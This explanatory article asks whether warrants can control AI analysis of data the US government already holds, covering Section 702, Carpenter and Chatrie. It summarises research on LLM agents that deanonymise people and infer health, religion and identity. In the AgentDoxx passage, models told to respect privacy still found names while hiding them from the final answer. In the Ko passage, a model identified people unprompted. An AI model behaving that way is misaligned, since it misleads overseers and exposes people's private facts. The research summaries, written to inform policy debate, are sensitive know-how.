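# Can Judicial Warrants Govern AI Analysis of Data the Government Already Holds?

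## What a warrant does, and what changes when the government already has the data

A search warrant is a judge's advance written permission for government officials to search a particular place or take particular things. Much of American surveillance law follows that model. Agents who want to enter a house or tap a telephone must first explain to a judge whom they suspect and why. The model fits less easily when the government already has the data. Agencies keep messages they have intercepted, buy records from commercial sellers and compile files while running public programs. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now infer facts about individuals from this data that no single record contains. Judges, legislators and scholars disagree about whether a court can control that analysis and what exactly a judge would be approving.

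### The ordinary warrant

The warrant requirement comes from the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches and sets the conditions for a warrant. Justice Elena Kagan restated what counts as a search in her majority opinion in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), a Supreme Court case about phone location records police had obtained from Google. Officials conduct a search when they physically intrude on private property to get information. Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), they also conduct one when they intrude on something a person tries to keep private, if society accepts that expectation of privacy as reasonable. If officials do neither, they have not conducted a search, and the Fourth Amendment does not require a warrant.

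Except in emergencies, officers normally need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime. A neutral judge with no part in the investigation must first find probable cause, which means a "fair probability" that the evidence is in the place the officers want to search and that it would help to catch or convict someone. The warrant must also describe the place and the things with particularity, so that the search stays within the reasons for it. Courts usually look at how large an area and how long a period the warrant covers. Officers with a warrant for a stolen piano may look in the garage, but they may not read the letters in the desk. The judge decides all of this before the search. An older decision that Kagan quoted says a search is "good or bad when it starts", and finding something incriminating does not make an unlawful search lawful.

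The amendment's framers were reacting to warrants that lacked these limits. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Searches and Seizures*, the English cases *Wilkes v. Wood* (1763) and *Entick v. Carrington* (1765) both began when officials arrested pamphleteers who had criticized the government and took their books and papers. The warrants named neither the suspects nor the places to search. In Wilkes's case the officials also took all the papers of forty-nine of his friends. Both men sued for trespass and won. American colonists objected to how customs officers policed smuggling. The officers held writs of assistance, which, according to the legal reference site Justia, let the bearer enter any house to look for "prohibited and uncustomed" goods and commanded all subjects to help.

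Lawyers call such papers general warrants. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) identifies a general warrant by the discretion it leaves to officials, who can use it for "general, exploratory rummaging". Software that runs over everyone's records is similar because it can also start without a suspect. But nobody enters a house, and the government may have obtained every record lawfully.

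### Wiretaps and spies

A telephone tap does not fit the usual warrant model well, because nobody can describe a conversation before it happens, and the tap picks up everyone who uses the line, including people no one suspects. Congress dealt with this in 1968 by adding conditions. According to *Electronic Surveillance*, the Justice Department's guidance for prosecutors, a wiretap order must state probable cause that named subjects are committing particular offenses and that the tap will pick up particular communications about those offenses. It must also state that ordinary methods have failed, look unlikely to work or are too dangerous, a condition known as necessity. The offenses must be on a list in the statute for telephone and face-to-face conversations, but can be any federal felony for email and text messages.

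The supporting affidavit must also rest on recent evidence. The Justice Department asks for evidence that someone used the phone for crime within the past six months, and for signs that the phone was in use within the past 21 days. Under the wiretap statute, in GovInfo's *Title 18*, an order may last only as long as its purpose requires, and no more than thirty days. Agents must also minimize, which in a wiretap generally means they stop listening when the conversation turns to matters outside the order.

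Intelligence work raised a separate problem, because agents who watch a foreign embassy are often not looking for evidence of a crime. Presidents had long ordered such surveillance without a judge's approval. In the 1970s a Senate committee under Frank Church found that the executive branch had also used it against Americans because of their political views. Congress responded in 1978 with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), as the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) recounts. The act created the FISA Court, which hears government applications in secret. For each target, the court must find probable cause to believe that the person or group is a foreign power or its agent, and that the target uses, or will soon use, the line or account in question. The first finding replaces the link to a crime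 that an ordinary warrant requires.

The court issued only 278 of these individual orders in 2025, with an estimated 606 targets, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Of those targets, 49 were US persons, which includes citizens, permanent residents and many US organizations. The judges look at the specifics of applications. In January 2025, for example, the court refused an FBI application because the government had not shown probable cause that a foreign power or its agent was using, or about to use, each of the places or facilities it wanted to monitor.

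### How Section 702 works

Section 702 of FISA removed the judge's decision on each target. It grew out of the Bush administration's surveillance after September 11, 2001, which collected communications outside FISA when one party was abroad and one seemed to have terrorist ties. After that surveillance came to light in 2005, the administration went to the FISA Court. In January 2007 the court approved the program and let the government itself decide whether it had probable cause to link someone on the line to Al Qaeda or an affiliate. When the program came up for renewal in May, the court required its own approval for every target. The administration complained of an "intelligence gap", the Congressional Research Service writes, and Congress passed a temporary law that August and then, in July 2008, Section 702, which has a judge approve the program instead of each target.

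Under Section 702, agencies may target people who are not US persons and whom they reasonably believe to be outside the United States, to get foreign intelligence. They compel American phone, email and cloud companies to hand over the target's communications. Each year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence send the FISA Court a certification listing the kinds of intelligence they want. The approved subjects are foreign governments, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and, since 2025, drug trafficking. The certification comes with three sets of rules. Targeting rules govern whose accounts the agencies may pick. Minimization rules govern how long they keep the messages, who sees them and what they may pass on about Americans. Querying rules govern how analysts search the collected messages.

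The court checks the package against the statute and the Fourth Amendment, reviews how well the agencies followed earlier rules, and approves it for up to a year. The review can force the government to change its rules. In February 2025, the court rejected the first drug certification because the minimization and querying rules did not make clear that information about US persons must be necessary to foreign intelligence, while information about foreigners need only relate to it. The government amended the rules, and the court approved them in April. Congress let Section 702 lapse on June 12, 2026, though according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), collection continues under a one-year approval from March.

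Program approval covers far more targets than individual orders do. ODNI reports an estimated 349,823 Section 702 targets for 2025, up from 291,824 in 2024 and 268,590 in 2023. The 2025 figure is more than 570 times the number of targets under individual orders, and the court issued three Section 702 orders that year, one of them the refusal. ODNI counts each phone number or email address as a separate target unless it knows that several belong to the same target, and a target can also be a group, so the estimate is not a count of individual people.

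### One email, from collection to use

Suppose a student in Ohio, a US citizen, writes to an engineer abroad about a job and mentions a medical appointment that week. The engineer uses an American email service. Analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA) expect to find information about missile parts in the engineer's account.

Three NSA analysts review the proposal to target the engineer, according to the intelligence agencies' guide, *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*. The email company then turns over the engineer's messages, including the student's. The Justice Department later checks the record of the targeting decision, but no judge has considered either the engineer or the student. The agencies call the collection of the student's messages "incidental" because the student was not the target. They have never produced a reliable estimate of how many Americans'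 messages they hold in this way. *Decoding 702*, from the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, disputes the word "incidental", arguing that the program sweeps in Americans by design. Both descriptions fit how the program works, since the agencies are not allowed to target the student but know that people abroad write to Americans.

The email is now in a government database. Minimization works differently here than in a wiretap, because the agency first collects everything in the target's account and applies most of the limits afterwards. Only trained staff may see the messages, and after a set period the agency must delete any it has found no reason to keep. The FBI receives a small part of the collection, tied to its open national security investigations. In 2025, that part covered about 3% of targets.

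Months later an analyst may search the store. Any search must be reasonably likely, based on specific facts, to retrieve foreign intelligence. A search for the student's name or address is a U.S.-person query, and further rules apply. At the NSA, lawyers approve such terms before anyone uses them to search the content of messages. FBI staff must write down a justification and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer, and the Justice Department audits every FBI U.S.-person query within 180 days. ODNI counted 7,413 U.S.-person query terms at the FBI in the year to November 2025. The FISA Court has approved the rules for these searches, but it does not rule on individual searches.

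The next step is inference. An analyst who opens the email might conclude only that the student knows the engineer professionally. Software could combine the appointment with dates, places and other people's messages to infer a likely diagnosis, or to score how closely the student is tied to the engineer's employer. It could also do this without starting from the student's name, by reading the whole store and ranking everyone in it. The querying rules apply to search terms, and a ranking of everyone has no obvious term to check.

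Use is the last stage. If the NSA writes a report, it normally replaces the student's name with a phrase such as "named U.S. person #1", and another agency can ask for the name if it shows a need to know. Prosecutors need the Attorney General's approval to rely on FISA information. They may use an American's incidentally collected messages against that person only in cases that involve national security or certain other serious crimes. A trial judge may then hear a challenge, but such cases are rare. In 2025, the government gave notice in six criminal proceedings that it meant to use certain FISA information. The government can also send a tip to another agency, or decide to look more closely at the student, without the matter ever reaching a courtroom.

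| Stage | Criminal wiretap | Individual FISA order | Section 702 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Judge approves subjects, offenses and line, for at most thirty days | FISA Court approves each target and account | FISA Court approves a year's rules; analysts pick the targets |
| Storage | Terms of the judge's order | Court-approved minimization rules | Court-approved minimization rules |
| Search | No new order | No new order | Court-approved querying rules; no judge for the single search |
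| Inference | No judge | No judge | No judge |
| Use | Trial judge, if prosecutors rely on it | Trial judge, if prosecutors rely on it | Trial judge, if prosecutors rely on it |

Judges exercise most of their oversight when the government collects data. For a long time that was sensible, because messages were hard to obtain and people then had to read them one at a time. The effort and expense helped protect privacy. In *Chatrie* the majority repeated an earlier observation that following a suspect for long was once "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken", and treated the loss of that barrier as a reason to extend Fourth Amendment protection to phone location records. AI removes a similar barrier to reading the data. A judge who approves collection on the understanding that analysts will open a small part of the data has not obviously approved a system that reads all of it.

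### What else the government holds

Intercepted email is one kind of held data among several:

- intercepted messages, from wiretaps, individual FISA orders and Section 702;
- purchased data, such as phone location histories from data brokers, which the government can say needs no warrant because people gave the information to a company;
- agency records, such as tax, benefit and immigration files;
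- police databases of camera footage and license-plate readings.

Outside interception, judges have often had no role even when the data was collected. For example, the Congressional Research Service reports that federal courts have generally rejected challenges to license-plate readers, typically because a plate on a car in plain view is not private. One company offers police an AI tool that can search the stored images for a "white F-150 with a ladder in the back". A federal district judge has wondered whether linking such images to a larger network, or enhancing them with AI, might at some point turn lawful camera use into an unlawful warrantless search, and asked, "But when?" In *Chatrie*, decided after the Congressional Research Service's report, the justices held that police conduct a search when they acquire location data from a company, but they did not have to decide what police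 may do with data they already have.

There are four views on how to fill that gap. The first is that only collection needs a warrant, because officials who look again at data they lawfully hold are not conducting a new search. The second is that a judge should have to find probable cause before each search of stored data about a particular person, however the government got the data. Supporters of the third, program approval, think it is enough for a court to approve the rules for a whole system every year and check that agencies follow them. Supporters of the fourth would rely mainly on Congress to pass statutes limiting what agencies may buy, combine and do with personal data, whether or not a judge reviews the case.

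## How AI draws sensitive facts from large data sets

The querying rules for Section 702 apply to search terms, but newer software can find people without anyone typing their names. It searches by meaning instead of exact wording, joins records from different databases, and uses a language model to analyze the results.

### Searching by meaning

A keyword index is much like the index of a book. It consists of a list of terms and, for each term, a list of the documents that contain it, according to *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a Texas Law Review note about Section 702 and AI. An analyst who types "chemotherapy" gets the documents on that word's list but misses a message that reads "third round on Tuesday, and my hair is already gone".

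A semantic index can find that message. A language model turns each document into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that documents about similar things get similar numbers. The software also turns the analyst's request into a vector and returns the documents whose vectors are closest. One common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. In a toy index with two numbers per document, a request with the vector (3, 4) scores 0.96 against a message at (4, 3) and 0 against a message at (4, −3). A request for "cancer treatment" would score high against the message about hair, even though they share no words.

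Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* gives a political example of this. An analyst asks who is organizing a protest, and the software returns someone whose messages never include the word "protest". Because the analyst did not enter that person's name, the search may not appear in the log of U.S.-person queries.

### Joining records about one person

Record linkage means working out which entries in different databases belong to the same person. It is easy when both entries contain the same phone number. Otherwise it depends on combinations of details, and surprisingly few are enough. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) recounts the classic results. Latanya Sweeney showed that the combination of ZIP code, birth date and gender singles out 87% of the US population. Another team found that four points of place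 and time identify 95% of the people in a mobile phone data set. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched Netflix's "anonymous" film ratings to public profiles on the film site IMDb, giving more weight to rarely watched films because a shared taste for them is better evidence of a match.

That kind of work once took tidy data and custom programming, or a skilled investigator with time to spare. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents, which are models that can run tools and searches over many steps, could do it without these. Each agent received a few of one Netflix user's ratings, with some of the stars and dates altered, and had to find that user among 1,000. With only two ratings and general instructions in English, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded 79.2% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for the older hand-built method.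 An agent running Claude 4.5 got 53.3%, so the advantage depended on the model. With eight ratings, every method was right at least 97% of the time.

### An example

Suppose an agency wants to know which of its 3,000 employees gave a reporter an internal memo. It holds staff email and personnel files, and it has bought location and shopping records from data brokers.

Semantic search picks out employees who wrote about the memo's subject, including those who never mentioned the memo. The location records list an advertising number instead of a name. But one phone is at an address in a personnel file at night and at the agency during the day, so the software links it to a woman in the budget office. A language model then reads everything linked to her and writes a profile. An agent repeats the process for the other 2,999 employees.

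| Records about the employee | What the model infers | What may be true instead |
|---|---|---|
| Phone in a hospital garage for four hours every third Tuesday; ginger sweets and headscarves on a store card | She is having chemotherapy | She drives her sister to treatment and shops for her |
| Phone beside a mosque most Fridays at midday; regular purchases at a halal butcher | She is Muslim | She volunteers at the food bank next door and likes the butcher |
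| Phone in the same park as the reporter's phone, twice in the week before the story | She leaked the memo | Their children play on the same soccer team |

The agency asked only about the memo. The illness and the religion turned up because the model was reading the records anyway.

### Retrieved facts and inferred facts

The phone's position in the park is a retrieved fact, which an investigator can check by opening the record and looking at the time. No record shows that the woman leaked the memo, so that is an inferred fact. Retrieved facts can be wrong too, for instance if she had lent someone her phone, but inferences can go wrong in more ways. The records may fit several explanations, as in the table. The linkage may have matched her to someone else's records, in which case every conclusion about her health is about that other person. Language models sometimes make things up. When software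 screens thousands of people, some will match a suspicious pattern by coincidence.

Predictions are even harder to check. Just Security points out that if a model flags someone as a future attacker and no attack follows, nobody can tell whether the model was wrong or something else prevented the attack.

Intelligence directives already require analysts to separate what they know from what they infer and to give sources that a reader can check. Just Security doubts that language models can meet this standard, because their output comes from statistical patterns in training data and cannot reliably be traced to a source. That seems too pessimistic about systems that must cite the records they use. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that linked about 99% of its guesses about social media users to particular posts. Two human reviewers judged the cited posts supportive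 in 85% of their ratings, against 33% for randomly chosen posts. But on real Reddit histories, a model that saw only the cited posts recovered the right answer 51.9% of the time, compared with 84.6% for the full system, so the citations left out much of what a successful guess depended on. An analyst who checked only those posts would often be unable to confirm the conclusion.

### What experiments have measured

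A single harmless post can contain several clues about its writer. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) analyzes a post that mentions traffic at a roundabout, a crowded mall before the sunset prayer, and the price of tea and snacks. The writer also remembers coming home from school and watching the opening of the 2010 Asian Games. The vocabulary and the price point to Qatar, and the memory points to an age of about 28 to 33. That age is plausible if the writer was a pupil aged 12 to 17 in 2010, but the writer could have been a teacher.

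With a longer history, an AI system can combine more clues about a person. Khan and colleagues tested their system on a synthetic data set with eight traits, including income, occupation and place of birth, and it was right 86.7% of the time. They counted any answer compatible with the truth as right, such as an age range that included the person's age. They also tested it on 208 real Reddit users with 93,591 comments in total, but only for age and sex. After the researchers removed comments that stated either trait outright, the system got age right for 80.8% of users and sex for 88.5%. It typically based a guess on about 3% of a user's comments. The system ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so these figures probably understate what current models can do.

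Other kinds of data also reveal personal traits, though less reliably. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) tested whether a model could infer Australians' traits from the advertisements they had seen online. The model picked the right age bracket 41% of the time, twice the rate of always guessing the most common bracket, and its average error was less than one bracket. Both the model and human judges had difficulty inferring income. *HiCoTraj* (2025) describes a way to infer demographic traits from movement records without first training a model on people whose traits are known. This matters for purchased location data, which rarely includes those traits.

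Lermen and colleagues tested whether models could identify people from their online posts. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages, removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, and gave an agent a summary of each person's posts. Using ordinary web searches, the agent correctly named 226 of them (67%) and wrongly named 25. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, so a million attempts would cost at most $4 million, which a national agency could afford.

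A second test was closer to what a government with two large databases might do. The researchers matched 987 LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 Hacker News accounts in four steps:

1. A language model condensed each account's posts into a short biography.
2. The software turned the biographies into vectors and found the 100 closest to a given LinkedIn profile.
3. One model chose the best match or declined to choose, and a stronger model checked the choice.
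4. The stronger model gave a confidence score, and the researchers discarded matches below a cutoff.

The system found 45.1% of the people when the cutoff was high enough that 99% of the remaining matches were right. The vector search alone found 4.4%, and a version of the Netflix method found 0.1%. Most of the gain therefore came from having a model read and compare the candidates.

An agency would probably get worse results than these with people who are trying to hide. The users had publicly linked their accounts, which suggests they were not guarding their identities, and everyone the researchers looked for was in the database. The system also finds a smaller share of people as the database grows. At a looser cutoff, where 90% of matches were right, it found 68.3% of people among 1,000 candidates and 55.2% among 89,000. Lermen and colleagues project that it would find about 27% among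 100 million.

Search histories reveal more than forum posts do. After excluding people who had searched for their own names, Ko and colleagues chose 40 histories from the logs AOL released in 2006, all of which repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests. An agent with web access identified 10 people whom the researchers could confirm from public evidence. Naming the person behind a history also connects them to their old searches about an illness or a debt. In a separate test, the researchers requested only an ordinary analysis of two data sets and did not ask for anyone to be identified, but Claude 4.5 still linked the anonymous person to a name in 16 of 20 cases.

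*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) is the most recent of these experiments and gives the clearest picture of the errors. Wen and Li wrote 822 synthetic interviews based on real people who had discussed their work publicly on Reddit, then asked models in 15 configurations to name them. The five best configurations named the right person for 47% to 48% of the interviews. Models often offered several names, and in the six strongest configurations with web search, only 18% to 45% of the names were correct. Among names that the models marked as high confidence, 89% to 97% were correct. An agency that followed every lead would mostly investigate the wrong people, though it would make far fewer mistakes if it acted only on the high-confidence names.

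The usual protections did not work well. Wen and Li masked the names of people, organizations and places in a sample of interviews that models had identified, and at least one model still identified 85.3% of the interviews. Instructions to respect privacy cut accuracy from 75.1% to 21.6%, but in 37% of the answers that withheld the name, the model had already found it during its searches, which a reviewer who read only the final answers would not know.

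None of these researchers used intercepted messages or government files. Agencies hold some data much richer than forum posts, and their records often already have names attached, so they can skip the hardest step, identifying the person. The measured error rates therefore do not apply directly to agencies, whose rates could be higher or lower.

### What governments are known to do

Federal agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses. The number of agencies taking part rose from 21 in 2023 to 41 in 2025, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*. In 2025, the Justice Department listed 170 uses that support law enforcement, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) listed 86.

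Some of the DHS entries match the techniques above. *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes the entry for a social media tool that uses record linkage to find a person's other accounts, phone numbers and email addresses "previously unknown to CBP", the border agency. Another tool, the "Hurricane Score", predicts how likely noncitizens in a monitoring program are to miss their check-ins, and officers may consider it when deciding how closely to supervise someone.

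The best-documented use of a language model is in ELITE, a tool that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has run since June 2025. According to DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory*, commercial language models extract addresses from rap sheets and warrants, and officers review the resulting leads. Hendrix, drawing on a user guide obtained by the news site 404 Media, describes a broader system that maps possible deportation targets and provides a dossier on each person, with a confidence score for the address. Both accounts can be accurate, because the language model may do only the extraction. The confidence score implies that an address may be wrong. DHS decided that the tool is not "high-impact" because its output is not a principal basis for decisions about individuals.

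The inventories are incomplete. The DHS list covers only unclassified, non-sensitive uses, and Hendrix found the risk management fields more than 80% empty. The FBI listed 50 uses in January 2026, but FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026) reported that the bureau's chief AI officer put the number of approved uses at 139 in August. The entries are also often too vague to show whether a tool retrieves records or draws conclusions from them. In FedScoop's *FBI expands AI-powered biometric, facial recognition capabilities, inventory shows*, a Brookings researcher summed up the descriptions as "search tool, chatbot, data outlier detection".

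Less is publicly known about classified systems. In May 2026 eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, agreed to put their most advanced AI on the Defense Department's classified networks "for lawful operational use", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026). The department said this would "streamline data synthesis", but Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI on classified networks* (2026) noted that it was unclear how the department would use the tools. The cybersecurity chief of the NSA, which is part of the department, expects AI to do "much faster" what now takes days or weeks, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026). The department also wanted to use Anthropic's models on purchased location and browsing data, according to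 New York Times reporting summarized in Scott's *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* (2026). These reports establish that the agencies have access to the models or want to use them, but not that anyone has run a language model over Americans' intercepted messages.

The FISA Court's opinions come closest to addressing that question, but the public versions are heavily redacted. In 2023 the court reviewed an NSA system that automatically builds smaller data sets from a larger pool of Section 702 messages. In 2024 it reviewed a CIA system that processes Section 702 data as it arrives. When an analyst chooses to include the CIA system in a search, it returns only information related to the search terms. The court approved both systems, partly because it distinguishes such processing from a search.

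*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* concludes that the CIA system "likely" resembles a search engine with a language model inside, since both process documents in advance and then wait for a request, but a keyword index also does this. The note also relies on reports that intelligence agencies are investing heavily in language models. These reports make its conclusion plausible, but the unredacted text does not show which kind of index the CIA has.

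## The view that only collection needs a warrant

The FISA Court's distinction between processing and searching fits the broader view that the Fourth Amendment controls how officials get information but not how they analyze it afterwards. On this view, if the government obtained its records lawfully, it may read them, sort them or run a language model over them without going back to a judge.

### The case for it

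Suppose a detective notices that the same phone number appears in two of her case files. She has learned something that neither file showed by itself, and it may lead to an arrest. Hardly anyone would say she needed a warrant to compare the files, because she entered no house, opened no letter and made nobody hand anything over. Supporters of the collection-only view would say the same about a computer that compares two million files, on the grounds that doing something faster does not make it a different act.

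The older cases support this view. Officials in *Wilkes* and *Entick* took people's papers, and the police in *Katz* obtained 18 minutes of recorded phone calls. Each case was about how officials got the information. Wiretap orders still work this way, since agents do not need a new order to search the recordings later.

Justice Samuel Alito's dissent from the Supreme Court's decision in *Chatrie* made an argument that also bears on inference. Google had used its files to make the police a spreadsheet showing where Okello Chatrie and others had been, but had not handed over the files themselves. Alito reasoned that a person may own a diary but not the "historical facts about his movements". If a suspect wrote a private memoir of his crimes, the police could ask his proofreader whether the suspect had been at the bank. An inferred fact, such as the budget officer's illness, is even harder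 to call someone's property, because no record contains it.

Any other rule also needs a point at which analysis becomes a search. Rereading one lawfully obtained email is presumably not a search. If ranking everyone in a database is one, the line falls somewhere in between, perhaps at the thousandth email or the second database, and no obvious principle determines where. Justice Kagan objected to such a line in *Chatrie*. The government had argued that police could look at a few hours of location data without a warrant, and she asked whether the limit would be two hours or six days, and how often the clock would reset. Supporters of the collection-only view can similarly argue that if quantity does not decide what counts as a search, lawful rereading remains lawful however much of it there is. This assumes that rereading is not already a search, which their opponents dispute.

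The view also relies entirely on the rules for collection. Those rules are strict for wiretaps but much looser for records that people have given to companies.

### Records that people give to companies

The third-party doctrine comes from two cases. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a man had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the canceled checks and deposit slips that investigators had obtained from his bank. He had "voluntarily conveyed" them to the bank, whose employees saw them in the ordinary course of business, and had taken the risk that the bank would pass them on to the government. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Court applied the same reasoning to the numbers a man had dialed on his landline. As the Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) explains, callers know that they must convey a number to the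 telephone company, so they assume the risk that the police may learn it.

The doctrine treats sharing information with a company much like confiding in a friend. If the friend tells the police, the person who confided has no Fourth Amendment complaint. Alito adds that the bank in *Miller* did more than store the customer's papers, since it did business with him and made records for its own purposes.

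Justice Neil Gorsuch questioned in *Chatrie* whether most Americans think they have no privacy in the records that their banks, pharmacists and doctors keep. In his view, the doctrine lets the government "search almost whatever it wants whenever it wants."

The doctrine also covered less in the 1970s, when a company's records about a customer were mostly a few kinds of paperwork. Those records now include much of what people do each day. If neither getting the records nor analyzing them counts as a search, an agency can build a detailed file on someone without asking a judge.

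### Buying instead of compelling

An agency that buys records does not have to order anyone to produce them, and supporters of such purchases argue that the government is doing only what any customer could do. The Supreme Court has let police go through garbage left at the curb and look down from an aircraft without a warrant. Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, made a similar case for buying location data. According to Lawfare, he said that "if any other person can buy it, and the FBI can buy it", he hoped the bureau was using it against child molesters and cartel leaders.

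In January 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told the office of Senator Ron Wyden that it bought phone location data, including data from phones in the United States. The agency did not think it needed a warrant to buy or use commercial data under *Carpenter v. United States*, the 2018 Supreme Court decision that protects some phone location records. In March 2026 Wyden asked FBI Director Kash Patel to commit to not buying Americans' location data. According to FedScoop (2026), Patel answered under oath that the bureau buys "commercially available information" in ways consistent with the Constitution and federal privacy law. His answer did not mention location, but The Washington Times (2026) took it as confirmation that the FBI buys location data collected through online ads. The newspaper noted that this reversed what his predecessor, Christopher Wray, had told Congress in 2023. Wyden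 called the purchases a Fourth Amendment violation.

The purchase argument matters only for records in which the customer still has a privacy interest. Under *Miller*, obtaining bank records is already not a search, so paying for them makes no constitutional difference. With phone location records, the government has to explain, because of *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, why a company's willingness to sell should end the customer's privacy interest.

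### Carpenter

Police suspected Timothy Carpenter in a string of Radio Shack robberies. Without a warrant, they obtained records from his wireless carriers showing which cell towers his phone had connected to. One carrier turned over 127 days of records, and the other was ordered to turn over seven. The Supreme Court based its holding on the shorter period, ruling that obtaining seven days of such records is a search.

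The justices had already considered long-term tracking in *United States v. Jones* (2012), in which police put a GPS device on a car and followed it for 28 days. The Court based its decision on the police's trespass on the car, but five justices also thought that tracking the car for that long intruded on privacy, even on public roads.

In *Carpenter* the Court refused to apply the third-party doctrine to phone location records for two reasons. First, they are far more revealing than dialed numbers or deposit slips, because a phone goes with its owner into homes and doctors' offices. Second, people do not share them in the usual sense, because a phone creates them whenever it is working and modern life is hard to manage without one.

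The Court called the decision narrow and left *Miller* and *Smith* in place. Some lower courts read it narrowly. Courts split over tower dumps, in which police ask for records of every phone that connected to a tower during a certain period. A federal court in Michigan held that obtaining five hours of this data was not a search because the period was too short, the Congressional Research Service reports, while another federal court held that even data from a short period was protected.

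### Chatrie

*Chatrie* began with a robbery in 2019, when a man took $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. The police could not identify him, so they got a reverse warrant, which starts from a place and time instead of a suspect. It required Google to search data from Location History, an optional service that logs where a phone has been, for phones within 150 meters of the credit union around the time of the robbery. Google found 19 phones, then gave the police two hours of movements for nine of them, and finally the names of three users, including Chatrie.

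| | *Carpenter* (2018) | *Chatrie* (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Police began with | A known suspect | A place and a time |
| Period the Court ruled on | Seven days | Two hours |
| Average readings per day | 101 | 720 |
| Precision | An area of one-eighth to four square miles | About 20 meters |
| How the record starts | Automatically, when the phone connects | The user turns it on, after repeated prompts |

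At those rates, two hours of Location History contains about 60 readings, compared with roughly 700 in the seven days at issue in *Carpenter*. The government argued that so little data reveals hardly anything, pointing out that a single stop at a doctor's office does not show the reason for the visit. But software that can combine the stop with other records weakens that argument.

Kagan, writing for five justices, answered that even a short record can show a visit to a psychiatrist or a criminal defense lawyer, and that the police could pick out everyone who attended a gun show or a political rally. More fundamentally, whether something is a search does not depend on how much officials find. An officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only a rug has still searched the house. The two-hour limit also did little to restrain the police, because they could choose those two hours from a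 record of everything. She called that power "a virtual panopticon". The government also conceded that tracking someone into a home for two hours would probably be a search. Kagan reasoned that the answer cannot depend on whether Chatrie went home, because officers cannot know in advance where a phone has gone.

The government also relied on the third-party doctrine, arguing that people could live without Location History because only about a third of Google's account holders had turned it on. Kagan replied that Google had prompted users repeatedly and had warned people with Android phones that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. The prompt did not say how often Google would record their location. She added that almost everything on a phone, including sending an email or storing a photo, requires the user to opt in to something, and that people do not give up their privacy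 "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do." The Supreme Court therefore held that police conduct a search when they get access to a phone's location history, even for a short period or from a company. It left the validity of the warrant to the court of appeals.

Gorsuch agreed that the police had conducted a search, but he would drop the *Katz* test because he thinks nobody knows how to apply it. He asked instead whether the records were Chatrie's "effects", a word in the amendment that originally covered most personal property. Google's agreement called the data the user's information and let Chatrie edit, export or delete it, and Virginia law treats computer data as property. In Gorsuch's view, Chatrie did not give up that property by leaving it with Google, any more than a driver gives away a car by handing the keys to a valet. Under the old dictionary definition he used,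 to search is to look through something to find something, so the police searched when they made Google go through the data and again when they examined the results.

That last step is awkward for the collection-only view because the government already had the data by then. But Gorsuch wrote only for himself, and the police had obtained the data through what he considered a search. He did not say what would follow if they had obtained it another way.

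Alito thought the Court should not have taken the case. Google had since changed how it stores the data, and Chatrie would probably lose anyway because courts generally admit evidence that officers obtained in good faith under a warrant. Justice Clarence Thomas joined only this part of the dissent. On the main question, Alito argued that Google was in the same position as the bank in *Miller*, because Chatrie had voluntarily given Google information that it used in its own business. He thought the police would win even under *Carpenter*, because they had asked for only two hours of data, they had centered the request on a public place, and the service was optional. Justice Amy Coney Barrett accepts *Carpenter* but agreed with Alito that it did not protect Chatrie, who had chosen to let Google record where he went in public.

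### What Chatrie leaves open

Alito predicted "seismic waves" from *Chatrie*. Dorf on Law's *Breaking Down Chatrie v. US, the Supreme Court's Landmark Fourth Amendment Decision* (2026) also treats the decision as a major change that sharply limits the third-party doctrine. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* calls the decision a modest extension of *Carpenter*. The holding is modest, since it covers only phone location and does not overrule *Miller*, but the reasoning about ordinary phone use goes further, because people also use their phones to shop, search the web and pay their friends.

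Alito asked how the Court would now treat Amazon purchases, Google searches and Venmo payments. He noted that bank records can show which churches and political groups people give money to and whether they have seen a psychiatrist. AI makes this gap in protection more important, because an agency that cannot get someone's location without a warrant may be able to infer much of it from card payments, which *Miller* still leaves unprotected.

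State courts disagree about web searches. The opinion in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* found no reasonable expectation of privacy in a defendant's Google searches for his victim's address, because people can avoid leaving such records, for example by using printed materials at a library or booking a restaurant by phone. This reasoning is hard to reconcile with what Kagan wrote about ordinary phone use. In *People v. Seymour*, Colorado's highest court treated a similar demand for search records as a search under the state constitution. The Congressional Research Service considers it uncertain whether *Chatrie* applies to search terms.

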